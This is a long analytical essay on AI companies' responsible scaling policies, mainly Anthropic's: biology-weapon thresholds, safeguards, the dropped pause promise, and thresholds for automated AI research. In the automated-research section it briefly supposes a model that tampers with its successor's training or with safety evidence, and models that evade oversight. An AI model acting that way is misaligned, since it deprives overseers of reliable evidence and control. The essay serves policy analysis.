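Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the general framework under the name "responsible scaling policy", as Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. By September 2024, 16 companies had said they would have such a framework in time for a summit in France in 2025.

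The early frameworks differed in how much they settled beforehand. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It promised to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that scored critical. An outsider could, at least in principle, have caught OpenAI breaking this promise. Google DeepMind named dangerous levels of capability and listed possible safeguards, but did not specify which safeguards went with which level, so it could decide later what its promise meant.

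### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and required ordinary precautions. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by making an attack cheaper or easier. At that level, Anthropic promised strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised to pause training and release if it could not put these protections in place in time.

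Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more by the time it needed them. At first it promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025.

Anthropic's policy left safeguards unspecified for the levels covering the most dangerous models, so its commitments were vaguest where they would matter most. The omission was reasonable, because nobody understood those models yet. The NIH had instead written its strictest recombinant DNA rules for the experiments it feared most.

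### Effective compute and the six-fold buffer

An if-then policy needs some warning before a model reaches the threshold, because a company keeps training its models between rounds of tests. Anthropic measured the distance in effective compute.

Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as the computing power used in training. It is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, so its effective compute goes up by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9.

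Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to repeating its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The company also had to design the tests with a six-fold buffer, so that a model that passed should need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. If a model only just passed and Anthropic then increased its effective compute fourfold before testing it again, the model would still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

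This requires testers to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and they couldn't. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

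The company replaced the six-fold figure with a requirement for informal estimates of how further progress would affect performance. It also admitted smaller lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, which few companies do. But the buffer was the part of the policy meant to guarantee lead time. Without a reliable forecast, the company can learn very little about its next model from testing its current one.

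### Safeguards switched on because of doubt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) sets out two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, which requires ASL-3 safeguards, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already has its own experts. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

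The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included trials of how much the model helped people make plans to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to get around the checks that DNA companies run on orders. Biologists also probed the model for dangerous advice. According to a summary of the *System card* published with the model, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the sort of help described in the lower threshold. The company released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards.

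Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards the previous autumn. Small AI models called classifiers read the user's request and score the main model's answer as the model writes it, so they can stop it partway. Afterwards, a model that needs little compute scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers against them. Vetted researchers can get exemptions from some filters.

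OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its "high" level.

These two decisions are the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. Both companies accepted some cost and inconvenience without proof of danger. Anthropic had the safeguards ready because it had been preparing them for a year and a half. Its policy seems to have been decisive, because it required the company to act even though the test was inconclusive.

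On 14 May, days before the release, Anthropic changed the security half of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that anyone could copy than from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible for an attacker with only a basic technical background. Still, Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it fitted the standard to the security it had built.

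### The cost of filtering biology

Filters also hinder legitimate science, because the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to poison them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work would look much like a request for help with a toxin, and a skilled attacker can make the two look even more alike.

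Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with broader biology filters than earlier models had. In August, the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% because so many had stopped harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the danger is greatest.

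An 85% cut within two months suggests that the first version was badly calibrated, but the company could correct it easily because the safeguards were in software. A laboratory building like the one in Heidelberg, which nobody asked to use at its highest level, can't be adjusted in the same way.

The filters do seem to address a real threat. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This shows that people ask worrying questions, but not how close any of them came to a weapon or whether the model's help would have made the difference.

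### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not tell whether its models had crossed the lower threshold. The models now passed most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) called this the "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they end.

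*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best public evidence of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 novice volunteers worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models of the time or one that had only the internet.

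The AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core set of tasks, with 5.2% finishing in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, though even this could have been chance.

These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. So few novices finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the results for single tasks are weak evidence of one. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The safeguards of May 2025 therefore probably came before the danger did, as should sometimes happen under a rule that requires safeguards when the danger is uncertain.

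The age of the models limits what anyone can learn from the trial now. The models were more than six months old when the results came out, and more than a year old when Anthropic tested its November 2026 model. A laboratory trial takes months because cells take time to grow and people take time to learn, and researchers can't do much to speed that up. If companies keep releasing better models every few months, the strongest form of evidence will always be about models they have already replaced.

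Ambiguity also weakened the policy's influence on others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event it could use to persuade governments and rival companies to act. It could impose safeguards on itself when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty turned out to be a poor argument for making everyone else do the same.

### A new definition for novel weapons

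After February 2026, Anthropic treated its leading models as being over the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. The question became whether they were also over the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. The wording of CB-2 has changed twice since 2025.

| Version | Whom the model helps | What counts as enough help | What Anthropic promises if a model gets there |
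|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A moderately resourced state programme with its own experts | A substantial boost, such as designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A moderately resourced team backed by experts | Significant help | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist, from the design of the weapon to its use | ASL-3 safeguards over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |

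The May 2026 version of the threshold is the most exact. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if the team could use it to do the whole job, including designing, testing and spreading the agent, but would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, even with the best AI of 2023. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19.

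ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, that the new wording is narrower. It counts only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help someone make a new weapon. For example, a model might let an existing team of experts work several times faster without replacing any of them, which the 2025 wording explicitly covered.

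The objection gained force within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds very close to the test the company used until May. The model might not have met the old test, which also depended on how destructive the weapons would be. Still, Anthropic had made the definition more demanding at an awkward time, and the change made a finding of "not crossed" easier to defend.

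The practical effect was smaller than the argument suggests, since Anthropic gave the public version of the model wider biology filters anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company was already making real decisions in the grey area, before a model had clearly crossed the line. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each tied to a particular obstacle that the model helps people overcome. This is a good suggestion because it would make the company say in advance what it will do in the grey area, where it now has almost complete discretion.

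### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about each later model. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty" (Anthropic). Later that month it decided that Claude Opus 5.5 did too, because the model had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)).

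An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and experts judged the results. Anthropic had apparently not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May. Human judgement is probably the right way to decide whether a model can replace a top specialist, but it is slow and hard for others to check.

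In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users and the same model with tighter filters, called Fable 5.2, to everyone else. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the main exercise, in which participants had 16 hours to work through a scenario with the model's help. Of the 16 participants given a scenario about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. In a scenario about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier.

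The ideas were much less impressive. No report on any model so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and treated small variations on old work as new discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but a poor judge of what was new or important. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

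Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted the method. Each model does a little better than the last, Anthropic reviews the evidence and decides that the threshold is still some way off, and nobody outside knows what score would have changed the company's decision. One day somebody will work around the weaknesses that limit these models, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

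He is probably right. The case that the model falls short of CB-2 now depends mainly on the model's poor judgement, while the time it saves has nearly doubled from one release to the next. If a later model, or a clever way of using this one, overcame this weakness, the rest of the capability would already be there. Anthropic could easily improve matters by publishing in advance the feasibility score at which it would treat a model as having crossed the threshold. That would not predict a sudden jump, but outsiders could see how close a model was to the threshold.

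### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest, keeps the same structure.

The biggest change is that Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get dangerous help from a model or steal its weights. Meeting that standard would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand theft by states. Anthropic says it will work towards this recommendation but can't commit to following it alone.

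Anthropic has also stopped listing the safeguards for future ASLs, saying such lists proved too rigid. It now uses the ASL label only for protections already in place.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what it has done to prevent that, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside review is compulsory if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require an outside review of all or part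 of any report. METR (2026) has reviewed one section of the February report.

In a report in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. The danger may have been slight, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them. But the classifiers were the main safeguard that the 2025 threshold had triggered. Even when a threshold triggers a safeguard as intended, there can be a gap in protection if nobody checks that the safeguard is running.

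The last new element is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on and describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds at least as many ways past the biology filters as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is useful work, and the goal was specific enough that an outsider could ask for the evidence, but Anthropic would have faced no penalty beyond embarrassment if it had missed it.

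### Did Anthropic drop the promise when it began to bind?

The 2025 version of the policy opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3 has no such promise, and critics have accused the company of dropping it as soon as keeping it might require a sacrifice.

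Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests were ambiguous, which had weakened the public case for strict measures. Governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. And some of the safeguards it had imagined for the higher levels might be impossible for one company. RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

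The timing supports the critics. Two weeks before version 3 removed the lower threshold for automated research, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The company also acknowledges that it restructured the policy before it reached the higher levels. It could have made the same argument about competition in 2023, since it already had rivals when it made the promise.

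In Anthropic's favour, the company did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Its old promise was also less firm than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company did little to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional.

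So the charge is fair about future safeguards, especially protection against theft by states, but wrong about the safeguards that the biology threshold had already triggered. Anthropic gave up only the part of its promise that would have required it to fall behind its competitors.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later partly accepted it. In their view, when Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, it could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the added risk. It could also have openly dropped the promise and offered more transparency. They prefer this last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice when it had crossed a threshold,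 because crossing one could be expensive.

They still have serious complaints. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and that a report of high risk would alarm governments less than a pause would. The company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out of its reports. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied the original policy, will drop the pause commitment too without publishing similar reports.

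Their preference for honesty is persuasive if the only alternative was a promise that Anthropic would have broken, but that comparison leaves out what the promise did while people believed it. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had argued in 2024 that such commitments would let companies try out rules that governments could later enforce. Legislators who hoped to build on the original policy have now learned that Anthropic was unwilling to carry out its strictest part alone. That strengthens the case for a law that binds every developer, which is also Anthropic's conclusion.

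In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It also promises to delay a model that has passed its automated-research threshold if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet argue convincingly that the risk is contained. In a securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

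On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a larger sacrifice than the biology threshold required of Anthropic. But the pause doesn't cover development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also presents the company's latest steps as voluntary. Anthropic can therefore end the pause when it likes, without having to show satisfactory results on any particular test.

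## Setting a threshold for automated AI research

The threshold that Anthropic said it had met in November 2026 is for AI that does AI research. AI companies treat automated research as a hazard, though it harms nobody by itself, because it could speed up progress so much that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them.

Suppose a company expects that in 18 months it will have a model that could help design new biological weapons, and it needs 12 months to build safeguards. It has six months to spare. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, the model arrives in nine months and the safeguards are three months late, even though work on them stayed on schedule.

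Automation could also speed up the safeguards, since an automated AI researcher could work on safety, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues. That would help most with software, such as misuse filters, less with laboratory trials, and hardly at all with treaties. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

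People could also lose control of the process. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. A model that did even part of this work might tamper with its successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe.

### Three companies' definitions

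The definitions below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The security levels are RAND's.

| Company and level | A model reaches the level if | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (research and development) | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, full logs of critical development work and regular alignment tests. It recommends roughly Level 4 security for the whole industry |
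| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Level 3 security |
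| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | It could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 security, provided the whole industry adopts it |

OpenAI's text dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May. But by August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

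Small differences in wording could lead to different decisions about the same model. A model that could replace every researcher, but at three times the cost, would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's automation level.

Of the three, only OpenAI has a rule that requires it to halt development whatever its rivals do, but its trigger is also the hardest to reach. OpenAI would have to make an advance such as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks instead of about 20, and keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, it would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it confirmed that it had to stop. The other half of the definition, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger the halt sooner, but the definition includes no test for recognising one.

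The High level is meant to give earlier warning. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds close to the High level, which requires stronger security but not a halt.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so.

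The company runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to the critical level, and sets an alert threshold below that level. The gap should be wide enough that no model can cross it between one full assessment and the next. Testers also give the model extra tools and computing power to imitate the systems that people are likely to build with it later.

Suppose the critical level on a test is a score of 80, and models gain 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 is enough, because a model that scores 69 will reach only 79 by the next assessment. If automated research doubles the pace, the same model will reach 89 by then, passing the critical level before any assessment sets off the alert. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up, but it has to notice the speedup first, and it gives no figure for the gap between the alert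 and the critical level. Anthropic once gave a figure, its six-fold buffer, but found that it couldn't predict well enough to use it.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test proves too easy, but it also lets a company in a hurry change the threshold to avoid a delay.

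The arrangement suits misuse by outsiders better than automated research. The policy sets only one fixed point for a full assessment of a new frontier model, before its first release outside the company. But a model can speed up research as soon as the company's staff start using it, which may be much earlier. Once a model has reached a research level, Google DeepMind must also approve "high-risk" uses inside the company, but further development doesn't need that approval. Another weakness is that a model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used the model to speed up progress.

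Google DeepMind can learn a good deal about automated AI research from its own records, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than its own staff at using its models for that research. It lacks this advantage with biological weapons, where attackers may try harder than its testers to draw out what a model can do.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model reaches one of these levels when the company can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. The company then has to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own use of the model. This level is similar to the intermediate warning levels that a LessWrong post proposed for Anthropic's biology thresholds, and it could apply well before AI can do a research team's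 work.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows nine-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because yearly gains multiply, effective compute would then grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, rather than 18.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Researchers don't make the chips, so computing power would still triple. Even if they improved algorithms twice as fast, efficiency would grow 3 × 3 = 9 times and effective compute 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is a year and a half of normal progress in one year. To reach 81 times while computing power only tripled, they would have to increase efficiency 27 times, which is three years of normal improvement in algorithms.

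Even 27 is generous, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers. If they think of twice as many ideas without getting more computers, some of the ideas have to wait to be tested. Anthropic itself notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The current text also requires the pace to be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

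That choice of baseline matters because progress has sped up before for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. Most of the years from 2018 to 2024 came before that change, so the current baseline sets a higher bar than the February wording did. It also makes another such breakthrough harder to mistake for automation.

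Nobody knows how much more productive researchers would have to become for progress to double. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that its Claude Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It argues that speeding up everyone's work 40-fold would far more than double progress, and guesses that a five-fold speedup would be enough. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies that doubling progress would take about an eight-fold speedup.

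A four-fold gain left the company far from the threshold if Anthropic was right, but a real gain of that size would have put it almost there if Redwood Research was right.

### How the evidence changed during 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. This judgement was becoming harder to make, and it required what Anthropic called "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

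Anthropic supplemented that judgement with a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, published the same day. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Publishing the report was a good way to handle an uncertain result, much like the decision to switch on biology safeguards in 2025. It was also less burdensome than that decision, since the company did not have to hold anything back.

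In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). A month later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

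Anthropic made that estimate by having its own models rate the work, which people still supervised. The figure measures who led the work, but not how much faster the work went or how much it mattered. Claude could lead hundreds of minor tasks while people led the few that decided whether the next model was any better. The models that did the rating are also closely related to the model they rated, and may share its blind spots. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be only an error in the ratings.

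The strongest evidence came from outside the company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR studied internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

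METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

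Ajeya Cotra read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic said in its 10 November filing that it had met the threshold.

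The case was closer than this sequence suggests. Anthropic's definition requires progress to be at least twice as fast as both the fastest earlier pace and the pace the company would expect without AI. On a simple reading, METR's central figures just meet the first condition, because the pace rose from 1 to 2, but narrowly miss the second. If AI caused 0.8 of that increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). But the definition also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and the pace seemed to be rising, so the company was right to treat the threshold as met.

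### Which measures give warning?

OpenAI's second post titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026) groups its measures into inputs, such as how much researchers use AI agents; the research process; and outputs, such as code, experiments and scores on capability tests. Inputs should change first and outputs last. Measures that change earlier give more warning but are harder to interpret.

Tests on research tasks can give warning well before the threshold, because a model has to be able to do research before it can speed it up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At the newer rate, that length grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

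Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This measure is especially useful because judgement is one of the main things people still contribute. But nobody has worked out what score would correspond to a doubling of progress, so such tests can show that the threshold is getting closer but not how far away it is.

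Staff surveys are quick and can also give early notice, but they rely on people guessing at their own productivity, and a company then has to convert those guesses into a pace of progress. Estimates of the productivity boost needed to reach the threshold range from five-fold to 40-fold, so the same survey result could be read as alarming or reassuring.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor warning sign. Claude was already writing about 80% of Anthropic's code by June, two months before the company reported that its research had not yet doubled in speed. The share can't rise much further, even if the models become much more capable. Counts of agents' work have a similar problem. OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn), but it expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

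The share of research that AI leads looks more promising, and it would show how close a company was to replacing its whole research staff. But it would have been misleading for the other half of Anthropic's definition, because AI that helps people can double the pace long before it replaces them. Claude led only a quarter of the work in one month, and Anthropic declared the threshold met about three months later.

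*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes another way to track automation. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. A similar list for AI research could show which tasks still require people and are therefore holding back full automation.

The measured pace of progress is the indicator closest to what the threshold describes, but it mostly confirms a speedup after it has happened. Analysts need several new models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release, and then they have to work out the cause, which METR could do only with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR compared the recent pace with the period up to October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met 13 months after that. If the pace averaged twice the old one during that time, the company had made progress that would have taken more than two years at the old pace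 before it made the declaration.

A company could get earlier notice by requiring modest safeguards based on the task tests and stricter ones based on the measured pace. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The company has not set any such threshold for automated research since it dropped the entry-level one.

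### Who decides that a model has crossed?

All three companies judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's policy, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and finds little outside accountability.

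A company is more tempted to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would require larger sacrifices. Anthropic's declaration that its threshold had been met committed it to few new sacrifices under its policy. It had launched the promised security projects by April, and it would have to delay development only if it were clearly ahead of its competitors. Under OpenAI's Critical level, a similar finding could stop the company's main work. Anthropic's declaration is therefore weak evidence that a company would be equally frank when it had more to lose.

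METR's assessment is the most serious outside check so far, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since a detailed account of how to automate research would help spread the hazard.

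METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on evidence it had to leave out. But it said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust METR, though they no longer have to trust Anthropic alone.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports must also have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can say whether they think Anthropic withheld too much from the published version. In September, the company announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside Anthropic, with access like that of its own risk staff, to check its safety practices and monitor measures such as the 26% figure.

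Giving evaluators permanent access would reduce the delay in measuring progress, because they could track the pace from month to month instead of reconstructing it afterwards. They could also see models that staff were already using for research but the public didn't know about. Evaluators could report that a model had crossed a threshold, but under Anthropic's policy its own executives would still decide how to respond.

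## Cyberattack capability in 2026 and the thresholds meant to catch it

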